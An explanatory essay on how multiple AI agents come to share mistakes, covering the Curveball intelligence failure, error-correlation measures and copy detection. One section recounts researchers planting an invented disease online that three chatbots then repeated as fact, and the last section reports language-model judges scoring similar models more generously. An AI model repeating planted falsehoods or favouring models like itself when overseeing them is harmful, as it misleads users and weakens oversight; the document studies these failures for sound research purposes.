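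Developers also train models on text written by other models, either deliberately, to pass on a stronger model's abilities, or because the web now contains so much of it. A mistake made by the older model can then appear in several newer ones from different companies. Tracing the mistake requires knowing which models produced the training text. A developer can have a record of this for text it ordered from a particular model, but often not for text collected from the web, because nobody labelled the pages. How often different models make the same mistakes has to be measured.

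### One informant behind many assessments

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies jointly stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile facilities for making them. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found neither. The WMD Commission traced the error mainly to one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball.

Curveball appeared at a German refugee centre in 1999, according to a CBS News report that the National Security Archive summarised. The Commission withheld the name of the foreign service that questioned him, but the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* identified it as Germany's. The service refused the Americans direct access to him and passed its notes to the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon. Between January 2000 and September 2001, that agency circulated almost 100 of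 his reports about mobile weapons factories. It did not try to vet him, because its officers saw it as a conduit and left the vetting to the analysts who read the reports.

The assessments became more confident while their main source stayed the same. In December 2000 a special report attributed the claim to a single source and warned that nobody could confirm it. In October 2001 a CIA weapons centre judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three biological agents. By September 2002 the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, was telling Senate committees that "we know" Iraq had mobile production units. The Commission saw a similar danger in the president's daily briefing, where repeated articles on one topic could look like confirmation even if they all came from the same source.

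Three other informants each gave one report that seemed to support Curveball. One, another asylum seeker, retracted his statement in October 2003. The second described fermentation equipment on trucks and railway cars, and the Commission found problems with him too. The third was supplied by the Iraqi National Congress, an opposition group, and the Defense Intelligence Agency declared him a fabricator in May 2002. His report was back in use by July because the agency had issued a warning about him but had not withdrawn the report. The October 2002 estimate nevertheless attributed the claim about mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources".

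Analysts also had satellite images of places Curveball had described, and American contractors had found that his design for a mobile factory would work. A CIA officer who distrusted him objected that this showed only that he had been to the places, not that anyone made weapons there. One image contradicted his account by showing a wall across the path he said the trailers used. Analysts suggested that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them. The analysts' shared belief that Iraq was hiding weapons was a hidden common cause, because it influenced how they interpreted every new piece of evidence.

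In the autumn of 2002, a representative of the foreign service told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be making things up. The division chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had other evidence. By his account, he learned how much depended on Curveball only around the time Secretary of State Colin Powell was preparing to present the claim to the United Nations in February 2003. Officials disagree about how far up the CIA the warnings went, but no warning reached Powell.

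After the war, CIA analysts found that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year in which he said his office had started the secret programme. He also said he was present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers, but according to travel records, he was outside Iraq at the time. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and he couldn't explain the wall. The agencies then withdrew all his reports. They had no system for tracking which papers and briefings relied on which source, so they couldn't look up everything that needed correcting.

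A provenance graph would have shown that the case for mobile factories rested almost entirely on Curveball, though not that he was lying. It is less clear whether that would have changed the conclusion. The Commission attributed the failure mainly to strong assumptions about Iraq, which led analysts to treat one unchecked informant as sufficient.

### One invented disease in three chatbots

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease with her team to show her students how information gets into language models. They called it bixonimania and described it as a discolouration of the eyelids caused by blue light from screens. In early 2024 they put out two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online without peer review), according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. In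 Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström describes the clues they left. The author's university did not exist, and the paper stated that it was made up and thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as an intriguing and relatively rare condition. Google's Gemini said that too much blue light causes it, and OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were responses to questions that named the disease, which can lead a chatbot to assume that it exists. Others were responses to general questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström found that when she described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, then suggested bixonimania after ruling those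 out.

A patient who checked one chatbot's answer against the other two would have found that products from three large companies agreed. Their answers trace back to four web pages, all from one team and none based on an actual patient. Someone who stopped at the web pages would have counted four sources instead of one.

The claim could have reached the chatbots through their training data or through a live search. Osmanovic Thunström planned the experiment with Common Crawl in mind, but she also mentions that chatbots take in information from the web in real time. Live search seems more likely for answers that appeared so soon, since developers usually need many months to turn newly collected text into a finished model. Confirming which route the claim took would require the chatbots' retrieval logs.

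The claim then gained apparent scientific support. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, examined 250 patients in India with dark circles around the eyes. In their discussion, they call bixonimania an emerging form of the condition and cite another publication for it. Osmanovic Thunström says this mention in a peer-reviewed journal made language models treat the disease as more credible, though she gives no before-and-after measurements.

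The arrows in a provenance graph should follow individual claims, since one document can be an original source for one claim and a copy for another. The journal article contains original data on screen time. Banchhor and colleagues found that patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours, against 3.1 hours for mild cases. But those data don't concern bixonimania, which entered the article only through the citation. In a graph of whole documents, the article would still look like a new evidence root.

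### How many faults could carry the decision

A finished graph may contain dozens of points, and someone has to judge from it whether the agents' agreement is fragile. For panels of agents that vote on whether to take an action, He and Yu propose a single number called the *structural epistemic cut*, which is the smallest number of upstream faults that could together reach enough agents to carry the decision.

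Finding the cut starts with a list of the possible faults and the agents each one can reach. The list includes a separate fault for each agent, such as a slip in reading, that reaches no other agent. Let *h*(*s*) be the largest number of agents that any *s* faults can reach together. If the decision needs *m* votes, the cut is the smallest *s* for which *h*(*s*) is at least *m*. An exact answer can take a computer a very long time for large panels with many overlapping sources, but for five agents it takes a minute by hand.

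Suppose the company will drop the supplier if enough agents predict default. The credit report reaches four agents, so *h*(1) is 4. Adding the bank data brings in agent 4, so *h*(2) is 5.

| Rule for dropping the supplier | Faults needed | Where they could lie |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five predict default | 1 | Credit report |
| Four of five | 1 | Credit report |
| All five | 2 | Credit report and bank data |
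| All five, if they share a base model and its faults count | 1 | Base model |

Requiring unanimity raises the number from 1 to 2, but the cut counts only faults that lead to a wrong decision to act, not those that wrongly prevent action. An error in the bank data alone could now make agent 4 dissent and keep the company tied to a failing supplier.

He and Yu prove that adding voters can't raise the number if the threshold stays the same and the existing voters still rely on the same things. Suppose the company adds two agents, each with its own source, but still acts on any three predictions of default. The four agents that rely on the credit report are still enough, so the number remains 1. If the company instead required five of the seven agents to predict default, the number would rise to 2. The result is consistent with Condorcet's theorem, in which the threshold rises because a larger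 group needs more votes for a majority.

Changing the sources can also raise the number of faults needed for a wrong decision. If agents 2 and 3 switched to separate sources, the credit report would reach only agents 1 and 5, and a wrong three-of-five decision would need two faults. Adding a sixth agent that reads the credit report, while keeping the threshold at three, would lower that number back to one.

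The result depends on which faults are on the list. If two reviewers query different online services that draw on the same database, one fault in that database can affect both, but if the list omits it, two separate faults will seem necessary. He and Yu prove that adding a fault to the list, or discovering that a known fault reaches more agents, never raises the number of faults needed and may lower it. An incomplete graph therefore tends to make a panel look safer than it is, and they recommend treating unknown connections as shared.

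The cut is a lower bound on the number of faults needed to produce a wrong decision, as long as every vote for a harmful action counts as an error, every such error traces back to a fault on the list, and the graph includes every path by which a fault reaches an agent. It may take more faults than that, because a fault that can reach an agent won't always mislead it. The cut also doesn't measure how likely the faults are. A panel may be unsafe with a cut of 3 if all its sources are poor, or quite safe with a cut of 1 if its one shared source is almost never wrong.

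He and Yu tested the measure only in simulation. They used simple programs as reviewers instead of language models, and these programs failed at set rates once a fault reached them. With three reviewers and two votes needed, a fault in shared evidence led to harmful approvals in 97.3% of cases when the reviewers had the same model label and 96.8% when they had different ones. With separate evidence, the figure was 6.7% either way. The simulation confirms that the software follows the theory, but it can't show that using different models is useless, because this comparison left out faults that come from the model itself.

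To test real models, He and Yu also wrote 120 tasks, including the one about deleting a database copy. Each task comes with three sets of evidence, any one of which is sufficient if correct. In the 80 tasks where the action would be harmful, one set is corrupted. They have published no results from language models on these tasks, so it is still unknown how often real models would pass on such faults or notice them.

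### What the records can miss

A provenance record may be false. Bara notes that if a system gives more weight to independent evidence, its participants gain by hiding what they share. Honest agents can also get their sources wrong. When a language model lists the sources it used, it generates the list as it does any other text, so the list may contain errors or inventions. A log kept by the software that fetched the documents is better evidence, though someone with access could still alter it.

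Some sources have to stay secret. Intelligence agencies conceal their informants' identities, and the Commission found that analysts couldn't always tell from a report whose information it contained, so two reports from one person may look like reports from two. Bara suggests that cryptography might let people prove that their sources don't overlap without naming them, but nobody has yet worked out a complete scheme that also gives people a reason to be truthful.

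A graph can prove that agents share a source but not that they share none, because even an accurate and complete log traces sources back only so far. Sources that look separate may have a common origin beyond that point. Two datasets may describe the same unrepresentative group of people, and two sensors may be affected by the same interference. In the supplier case, the credit agency might have based its report on the bank's payment data. An error in those data could then reach all five agents, so even a unanimous verdict could rest on that one error.

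The opposite mistake is to discount agents for sharing something that doesn't affect their conclusions. An arrow shows that information was available to an agent, not that the agent's conclusion depended on it. Suppose all five agents look up the supplier in the same company register. An old postal address there won't change their verdicts, but a wrong registration number may lead all five to assess another firm. The logs would look alike in both cases, so the way to find out whether a shared source matters is to change the entry, rerun the agents and see whether their answers change.

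## What the reports alone can reveal about common origin

Sometimes a manager has no logs and can't rerun the agents, for example when the five verdicts on the supplier come from an outside service that keeps its sources secret. The manager then has only the reports and perhaps the agents' answers to earlier questions. These can contain signs that an agreement isn't independent, but they can't prove that it is.

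### Why identical reports can deserve different confidence

In the earlier example, two agents that are each right 70% of the time both say that the supplier will default. Their agreement raises the probability of default from 50% to 84.5% if they worked independently, but only to 70% if the second copied the first. Bara uses these two cases to prove that no method of combining reports can be correct in both without information from outside the reports.

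In both cases, the method starts from the same two verdicts of "default" from agents of known accuracy, so it must give the same probability, *q*. The two correct answers are 14.5 percentage points apart, so *q* must be off by at least half of that, or 7.2 points, in one of the cases. The best compromise is about 77.2%, which is 7.2 points too high if the second agent copied and 7.2 points too low if it didn't. Choosing *q* at random doesn't help, because the average errors in the two cases still add up to at least 14.5 points.

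For two agents of accuracy *p*, the unavoidable error is

*p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) ÷ 2[*p*² + (1 − *p*)²].

With two agents, this error never exceeds about 7.5 points, but it grows with the number of agents. Five unanimous agents justify 70% confidence if four copied the fifth, and 98.6% if all five were independent. Any single confidence level is therefore at least 14 points off in one of those cases.

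A manager can still make a reasonable estimate. If half of all second agents are copyists, Bayes' theorem gives a 75.3% probability of default after two matching verdicts. That figure is right on average over many such pairs, but it is too high for copied pairs and too low for independent ones. The manager also can't infer the share of copyists from two matching verdicts, so that assumption has to come from another source.

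### Agreement through a shared representation

A long record of answers shows how often the agents agree and which of them tend to agree with each other. But Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove that even an unlimited record can't distinguish a right consensus from a wrong one if all the agents' outputs pass through a *shared representation*. This is an intermediate description of each case, such as a credit report or the features that a common base model picks out, and the truth affects the agents' outputs only through it. In statistical terms, the outputs and the truth are independent given the representation.

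The pattern of votes depends only on how often each representation occurs and how the agents respond to it, not on how often it is correct. Very different levels of accuracy can therefore produce the same pattern of votes.

The earlier example of agents that share a credit report illustrates this. Suppose half of all suppliers have an alarming report and half a reassuring one, and each of five agents independently reads the report correctly five times in six. The majority then follows the report 96.5% of the time. The majority is correct for 77.9% of suppliers if the report is correct for 80%, and for 22.1% if the report is correct for only 20%. Yet in both cases the agents are unanimous on 40% of suppliers, and the rates of four-to-one and three-to-two splits are also the same in both.

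The votes alone don't rule out a credit report that is usually wrong. Most managers would dismiss that possibility based on what they know about credit reports. Even if the manager assumes that the report is right at least half the time, the manager can conclude only that the majority's accuracy is between 50% and 96.5%.

Statisticians have methods for estimating agents' error rates without knowing any correct answers. The best known, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, infers a hidden factor that would explain the pattern of agreement, and users usually take that factor to be the truth. Chang and Zhang point out that users can't test this assumption from the outputs. In the credit report example, the hidden factor is what the report says, so the method would estimate each agent's accuracy at 83%. That is how often the agents read the report correctly, but they are right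 about the supplier only 70% of the time.

Chang and Zhang describe an imaginary conference at which three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 submitted papers, and human experts accept 120 of the 200. Unless the reviewers err independently, their nominations would be equally consistent with the experts accepting all 200 papers or none. Learning how many the experts would accept requires judgments from outside the group of agents, which the paper explains how to collect through random checks.

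The theorem concerns records that don't include the correct answers. A record is much more informative about common origin once someone knows which of the agents' past answers were wrong.

### Shared mistakes in manuscripts and directories

Scholars who edit ancient texts have dealt with a similar problem for about two centuries. The original is lost, and the surviving manuscripts are copies of copies, usually with no record of which was copied from which. In Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020), Paolo Chiesa explains how editors use shared errors to reconstruct the manuscripts' family tree. Two manuscripts that share the correct wording need not be closely related, since separate lines of scribes may each have preserved it. But if they share a strange mistake, one scribe probably made it and later scribes copied it.

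Chiesa's example is Seneca's satire on the dead emperor Claudius. Its three main manuscripts are now in St. Gallen, London and Valenciennes. Where the St. Gallen manuscript correctly has "ac talibus" ("and such"), the other two have "actibus", which makes no sense in the sentence. Each of the three also contains errors that the others lack, so none is the source of another. The London and Valenciennes manuscripts must therefore descend from a lost copy that contained "actibus". When they agree against St. Gallen, an editor should count one witness on each side instead of two against one.

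A shared error is good evidence of a link only if it is hard to make twice by chance and hard for a later scribe to notice and correct. The same two manuscripts replace "mimum", a rare word for a kind of theatre show, with the very common "nimium". Two scribes could easily have made that slip separately, so Chiesa doesn't treat it as proof of a link. According to the University of Helsinki's *Error, indicative or significant*, some scholars regard an error's usefulness as evidence as a matter of degree and give different errors different weights.

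Publishers have created such errors on purpose. Mapmakers add invented streets to their maps, and a telephone company in Kansas put fictitious listings in its directory to catch copyists. A rival's 1983 directory had 46,878 listings, of which 1,309 were identical to the company's. Four of the 1,309 were fictitious, so the rival could not have obtained them by surveying households, though it could in principle have collected the rest that way. Similarly, three chatbots could hardly have arrived separately at bixonimania, an invented disease.

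The method works less well when a scribe has used two manuscripts, which editors call *contamination*. A careful scribe can correct each one's errors from the other. The resulting copy lacks the errors that would have revealed its sources, so it may look like the best surviving manuscript even though it is entirely derivative. The German scholar Paul Maas wrote that nobody had found a remedy for contamination. Language-model agents that read several sources and correct obvious mistakes as they write could hide the origins of their reports in the same way.

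### Calculating the probability of copying

In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava turned the same principle into a calculation for databases that may have copied from one another. One of their tests used online bookshops, which often list different authors for the same book. For that test, they assumed that any two shops have a 20% chance of being dependent, that a copier takes 80% of its entries from its source, and that 20% of independently written entries are wrong. They also assumed that each book has 100 possible wrong entries, all equally likely.

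The calculation compares how probable each result is with and without copying:

- **Same true entry.** Two independent shops are both right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. With copying, the figure is 76.8%, so the result multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2.
- **Same false entry.** Two independent shops are both wrong 4% of the time, and their wrong entries match once in 100 such cases, or 0.04% of the time overall. With copying, the figure is about 16%, so the result multiplies the odds by about 400.
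- **Different entries.** A shop can't have copied an entry that differs from its source's, so each difference multiplies the odds by 0.2.

Starting from odds of 0.25, which correspond to 20%, these factors give the following results for two shops that both list the same ten books:

| Same true entry | Same false entry | Different entries | Probability of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 61% |
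| 8 | 0 | 2 | 4% |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 93% |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 99.98% |

In each of the last three rows, the shops agree on eight books out of ten, so a measure of how often they agree would give all three rows the same score. Yet a single shared mistake raises the probability of copying from 4% to 93%.

Shared true entries can also be evidence of copying when the sources are poor. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with databases of American state capitals. Two databases that are right 99% of the time share four true capitals, which lowers the probability that they are independent only from 80% to 79%. Another two that are right 20% of the time share one true capital and three false ones, including Miami for Florida, and the probability falls to 0.004%. The true capital they share multiplies the odds of copying by about five, because two poor databases would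 seldom both be right by chance.

Shared mistakes are much weaker evidence of copying when there are few ways to be wrong. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two independent agents that are both wrong always match. With the other bookshop figures unchanged, a shared mistake then multiplies the odds of copying by only 4.2, and the probability in the third row of the table drops from 93% to 13%. A shared mistake is also weaker evidence when many shops make it. If half of all wrong entries for a book are the same, finding that entry at two shops multiplies the odds by about 8 instead of 400. Revenue figures or dates from the supplier agents' past reports would therefore be better for detecting copying than their verdicts of "default" or "no default".

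### Finding the copies and the truth together

The calculation requires knowing which entries are false, but a false entry can win a majority vote if enough databases have copied it. Dong and colleagues therefore alternate between estimating which databases copy and estimating which entries are true. Their method first estimates which databases are dependent, without deciding which entries are true, then takes a vote that gives probable copies less weight. It uses the winning entries to estimate the dependence again, and repeats the process until the results stop changing.

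In one of their examples, five databases list the employers of five researchers. Two of the databases copied a third, with a few slips, so a simple majority vote is wrong about three of the researchers. In the first round, the method puts the probability of dependence at 87% for the two databases outside the copying group, which agree on three researchers, and at 99% for each pair inside it. The vote then treats every entry the two outside databases share as true, and their probability of dependence drops to 18%. The pairs in the copying group share false entries and stay at 97% or above. The final vote is right about four of the five researchers.

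This doesn't contradict Chang and Zhang's theorem, because the method adds an assumption that the data can't confirm, that an independent source is more likely to give the true entry than any particular false one. The results can be worse when the true entry is only slightly more likely. In simulations with ten independent sources that were wrong 90% of the time, those sources seldom agreed, and the method could still choose entries that nine copiers had repeated, even though it had detected the copying.

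Dong and colleagues tested the method on 877 bookshops with 24,364 listings, and checked the results against the covers of 100 randomly chosen books. A simple majority vote gave the correct authors for 71 books. Allowing for copying raised this to 83, and also allowing for differences in the shops' accuracy raised it to 87. The improvement is good evidence that discounting suspected copies helps, but only indirect evidence that the suspicions were correct, because the test didn't check whether the suspected shops had really copied.

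A high probability of dependence also doesn't show that one shop copied the other, since both may have used the same faulty catalogue. The method can therefore detect a common origin but can't always distinguish copying from a shared source.

Looking for shared mistakes can also miss copying. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that this method doesn't work well when sources copy from a good one, because a good source makes few mistakes for them to repeat. Several agents that rely on an excellent credit agency could have nearly perfect records and show no sign of dependence until the agency makes a mistake and they all repeat it.

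Copiers can also hide their copying. In another simulation, Dong and colleagues added sources that tried to replace a true entry with a false one, in competition with 25 ordinary sources. Even 1,000 added sources failed when they copied everything from one another, but six were enough when they copied only half of their other entries and filled in the rest at random.

### Similar wording and common origin

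A manager who has no record of past answers can still compare the text of the reports. Software can convert each report into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group reports whose embeddings are close. The manager can then use the number of groups to estimate the number of separate sources.

Bara tested this approach with the invented companies and revenue memos described earlier. For each of 200 companies, the language model wrote four reports, either all from one memo or each from a separate memo. A program then replaced the explanations with prepared text, so that the four were worded either alike or differently, and left the revenue estimates unchanged. Bara had first asked the model to write in different styles, but that changed how accurately it read the memos.

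Going from one memo to four raised the average number of groups by 0.040, which is indistinguishable from zero. If the grouping had worked as intended, the increase would have been three. Changing only the wording should have made no difference, but it raised the average by 1.425. When reports on a single memo were worded differently, the software treated them as separate sources and became overconfident. Its 95% intervals contained the true revenue 12.5 percentage points less often than when the same reports were worded alike.

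A different threshold for grouping didn't solve the problem. Bara set one using 60 other companies to balance the two kinds of error. With that threshold, the software grouped together 62% of the pairs that came from different memos but had similar wording, and it separated 85% of the pairs that came from the same memo but had different wording. No other threshold brought the larger of these two error rates below 85%.

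The experiment used one small model, one kind of artificial memo and one method of grouping. Its design also made the result for common origin almost inevitable, because the prepared explanations described only the general structure of the task and gave the software no clue to which memo was the source. The experiment shows that wording can badly mislead such software, but not how well the software would do with explanations that agents write themselves, which may mention figures or phrases from their sources.

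Embeddings of whole answers are also a crude measure of whether two agents reasoned alike. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the same questions in seven languages and compared pairs of correct answers, both as wholes and step by step. Of the pairs in the top quarter for whole-answer similarity, 52% to 67% were not in the top quarter for step-by-step similarity. Comparing steps is a better way to tell whether two explanations match, but matching explanations can still come from separate evidence.

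Shared specific details are usually better evidence of a common origin than overall similarity. If two reports give the same wrong revenue total to the last digit, they probably have a common origin, even if their wording is very different. That origin could be a shared memo, a copied report, or a tendency to miscalculate in a model that both agents run on.

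## Measuring how often agents make the same mistakes

Mistakes that agents share because of their models or training rarely show up in logs. A manager can measure them by giving the agents questions with known answers and counting how often they get the same ones wrong. The results can be used to calculate an *error correlation*, which is 0 if the agents' mistakes have no linear association and 1 if the agents are always wrong on the same questions.

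### From an answer key to an effective number

The test questions should resemble those the agents will answer in real use. For the supplier decision, the company could use 1,000 past suppliers, some of which defaulted, and give the agents the same documents, tools and instructions they will have in real use. Each agent should answer without seeing the others' answers. The models' training data should not contain the outcomes, because agents could then recall them and make fewer mistakes than they would on new suppliers.

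The format of the questions can change how often agents appear to fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave graduate-level science questions to a large pool of models. For every question in multiple-choice form, at least one model chose the correct answer. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions, every model failed on 10 of them. In a large pool, some model will usually pick the right option by luck, which hides the questions that none of them can answer. A company whose agents will write free answers should test them on questions without options.

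The next step is to make a table with a row for each question and a column for each agent, with a 1 where the agent was wrong and a 0 where it was right. Someone should check by hand the questions that every agent missed, because a mistake in the answer key makes all the agents look wrong together. Grading software can cause similar errors. An early version of Chen's grading software misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points, and Chen had to regrade all the answers.

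Each pair of agents then gets its own count. Suppose two agents are each wrong on 300 of the 1,000 questions and both wrong on 180:

| | Agent B wrong | Agent B right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A wrong | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Agent A right | 120 | 580 | 700 |

If their errors were independent, B would be wrong on 30% of the 300 questions that A missed, which is 90. They share twice that many. The *phi coefficient*, which is the ordinary correlation applied to columns of ones and zeros, turns this excess into a single number. With *a* and *b* for the two error rates,

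φ = (share both wrong − *ab*) ÷ √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*)) = (0.18 − 0.09) ÷ 0.21 ≈ 0.43.

Five agents form ten pairs. The average φ over those pairs replaces ρ in the formula for the effective number of agents. If the average is 0.43, five agents count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.43), or about 1.8.

That figure needs an interval, because a different sample of 1,000 suppliers would have produced a slightly different figure. The usual method is the *bootstrap*. A program draws 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats and keeping all the agents' answers to each question together. It then recomputes the effective number. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recommends this method for comparing classifiers and notes that several earlier comparisons gave no interval.

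For the pair above, the interval for φ is about 0.37 to 0.49. If every pair had that correlation, the effective number of five agents would be between about 1.7 and 2.0. With only 100 questions and the same proportions, that range would widen to 1.4 to 2.6. The interval accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled, not for a change of agents or a different kind of question.

The company should also compute φ separately for the suppliers that defaulted and those that didn't. A pooled figure can't show whether the agents share false alarms or missed defaults, and only shared false alarms weaken a unanimous prediction of default.

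Some shared mistakes can be detected without an answer key by checking whether models contradict themselves. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked models to judge pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one and so made the same mistake. The count of such cases is a minimum, because the check can't distinguish two models that both accept only the false claim from two that are right. In the models' written answers, the check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the test.

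### What each measure leaves out

Phi depends only on which questions the agents missed, not on which wrong answers they gave. Suppose that each of the 1,000 questions has four options, and that the two agents chose the same wrong option on 108 of the 180 questions they both missed. Their rate of agreement when both are wrong is then 60%, compared with the one third expected if they picked wrong options at random. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses this rate to measure similarity.

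This rate does not measure how often both agents are wrong. If two agents were each wrong on 300 questions but both wrong on only ten, and gave the same wrong answer on six of those ten, their rate would also be 60%, although their φ would be −0.38. On yes-or-no questions, the rate is always 100%.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of information. It starts from *error consistency*, a measure that *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) used to compare image-recognition programs with people. To calculate error consistency, take the share of questions on which two agents are both right or both wrong, subtract the share that their accuracy alone would predict, and divide by the largest value that difference could have. For the two agents here, the result is (0.76 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.43. Error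 consistency equals φ whenever the two agents have the same error rate.

Goel and colleagues count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. The observed agreement then falls to 0.58 + 0.108 = 0.688. The agreement expected by chance is 0.49 for both being right plus a third of 0.09 for both giving the same wrong answer, or 0.52. The adjusted measure is (0.688 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.35. Their full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a model that barely prefers an answer doesn't count as identical to one that is nearly certain of it.

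The *eigenvalue method* calculates the effective number for a whole panel. It arranges the φ values for all pairs of agents in a square table, with ones on the diagonal, and divides the number of agents by the table's largest eigenvalue, which reflects the strength of the most widely shared pattern of errors.

| Measure | Result in the example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Phi coefficient | 0.43 | Whether the wrong answers match |
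| Agreement when both are wrong | 60% | How often both are wrong |
| Goel and colleagues' measure | 0.35 | The pull of popular wrong answers |
| Eigenvalue method, five such agents | 1.8 effective agents | Agents outside the largest group |

Both Kim's baseline of one third and the adjustment by Goel and colleagues assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. If 80% of wrong answers to a question fall on one option and the rest are evenly split between two others, two independent agents that are both wrong will match 66% of the time, so a match rate of 60% would not be a sign of dependence. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) instead estimates chance agreement for each pair from the wrong answers of other models. This may overestimate chance agreement, since an option may be popular because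 all the models learned the same falsehood.

The eigenvalue method gives the same result as the averaging formula when every pair has the same correlation, but not when the agents form groups. Suppose that agents 1, 2, 3 and 5 in the supplier case, which all depend on the credit report, have a φ of 0.8 with one another and 0 with agent 4. The averaging formula gives 1.7 effective agents and the eigenvalue method gives 1.5. But the four similar agents together count as about 1.2 effective agents and agent 4 counts as 1, so a manager who knew the grouping could get 2.2 effective agents from the panel. The full table of φ values for each pair is therefore worth keeping alongside the summary figure.

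Unequal accuracy also limits φ. If one agent is wrong on 10% of questions and another on 30%, φ can't exceed 0.51, even if the better agent is never wrong alone. So Gorbett and colleagues also report φ as a fraction of the highest value that the two error rates allow. Some measures of diversity mostly reflect accuracy. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) audited five diversity measures and found that one was almost interchangeable with the members' average error rate, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

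A more serious problem is that no table of pairs determines how often three or more agents fail together, as Chen points out. Take three agents that are each wrong on 300 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, with every pair wrong together on 180. The φ of every pair is 0.43, and the effective number is 1.6. Both of the following panels fit that description:

| | Panel X | Panel Y |
|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 60 | 180 |
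| Exactly two wrong | 360 | 0 |
| Exactly one wrong | 0 | 360 |
| All three right | 580 | 460 |
| Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 9% | 28% |
| Majority verdicts that are wrong | 42% | 18% |

A manager who wants to know how reliable the agents' unanimous answers are should also count how often those answers were wrong, because the effective number can't replace that count.

Chen found a gap of this kind in practice. All 67 models in the pool were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, because the figure rests on only 17 problems. A standard statistical model that used only the correlations between pairs predicted 2.1%. Chen measured those correlations with the *tetrachoric correlation*, which treats each right or wrong answer as the result of a hidden continuous score and estimates how strongly those scores are correlated.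 It averaged 0.78, compared with 0.53 for φ. With φ instead, the statistical model predicted only 0.16%.

### Shared errors across hundreds of models

Kim and colleagues conducted the broadest survey. They used existing answers from two public leaderboards, one run by Stanford University and one by the company Hugging Face, and had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Agreement when both wrong | Expected from random choice |
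|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Nearly every pair of models matched more often than random choice would predict. Such counts can reveal links that aren't recorded in any log. For example, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong (about 22% of all the questions). Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

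They then used regression to see which features of a pair of models were associated with more agreement on wrong answers. On the Stanford data, sharing a developer added about 2 percentage points, while agreement was about 13 points higher if both models were one standard deviation above the average accuracy. On the Hugging Face data, higher accuracy added about 5 points, less than a shared developer (about 7) or a shared architecture, the basic design of the model (about 8).

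Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On two benchmarks, similarity beyond chance rose with accuracy. This could be partly because capable models miss mainly the hard questions, but similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions than on easier ones.

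Models that improve also converge on the right answers, so growing agreement alone wouldn't show that their errors are becoming more alike. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) shows how growing agreement can be misread. Its measure of agreement between two models rose from 0.056 for pairs released in 2024 to 0.178 for pairs released in 2026. An earlier version of the paper concluded that more capable models agree more with one another but not with human readers. The authors then measured agreement with readers, found that it had risen by a similar factor, and withdrew the claim.

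Shared mistakes matter most when one model checks another. Developers often use a language model instead of a person as a *judge* to score other models' answers. Kim and colleagues simulated judges that marked an answer correct whenever it matched their own. Such a judge accepts every mistake it shares with the model it scores and rejects correct answers that differ from its own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

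Goel and colleagues gave judges more freedom by having nine models mark, without an answer key, the written answers of 39 models to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that correlation could reflect quality, since a capable judge resembles a capable model. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. A Qwen judge, for example, scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a Llama model at 67%, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. The experiment doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher scores, because the researchers couldn't make a model less similar to its judge while keeping everything else about it the same.

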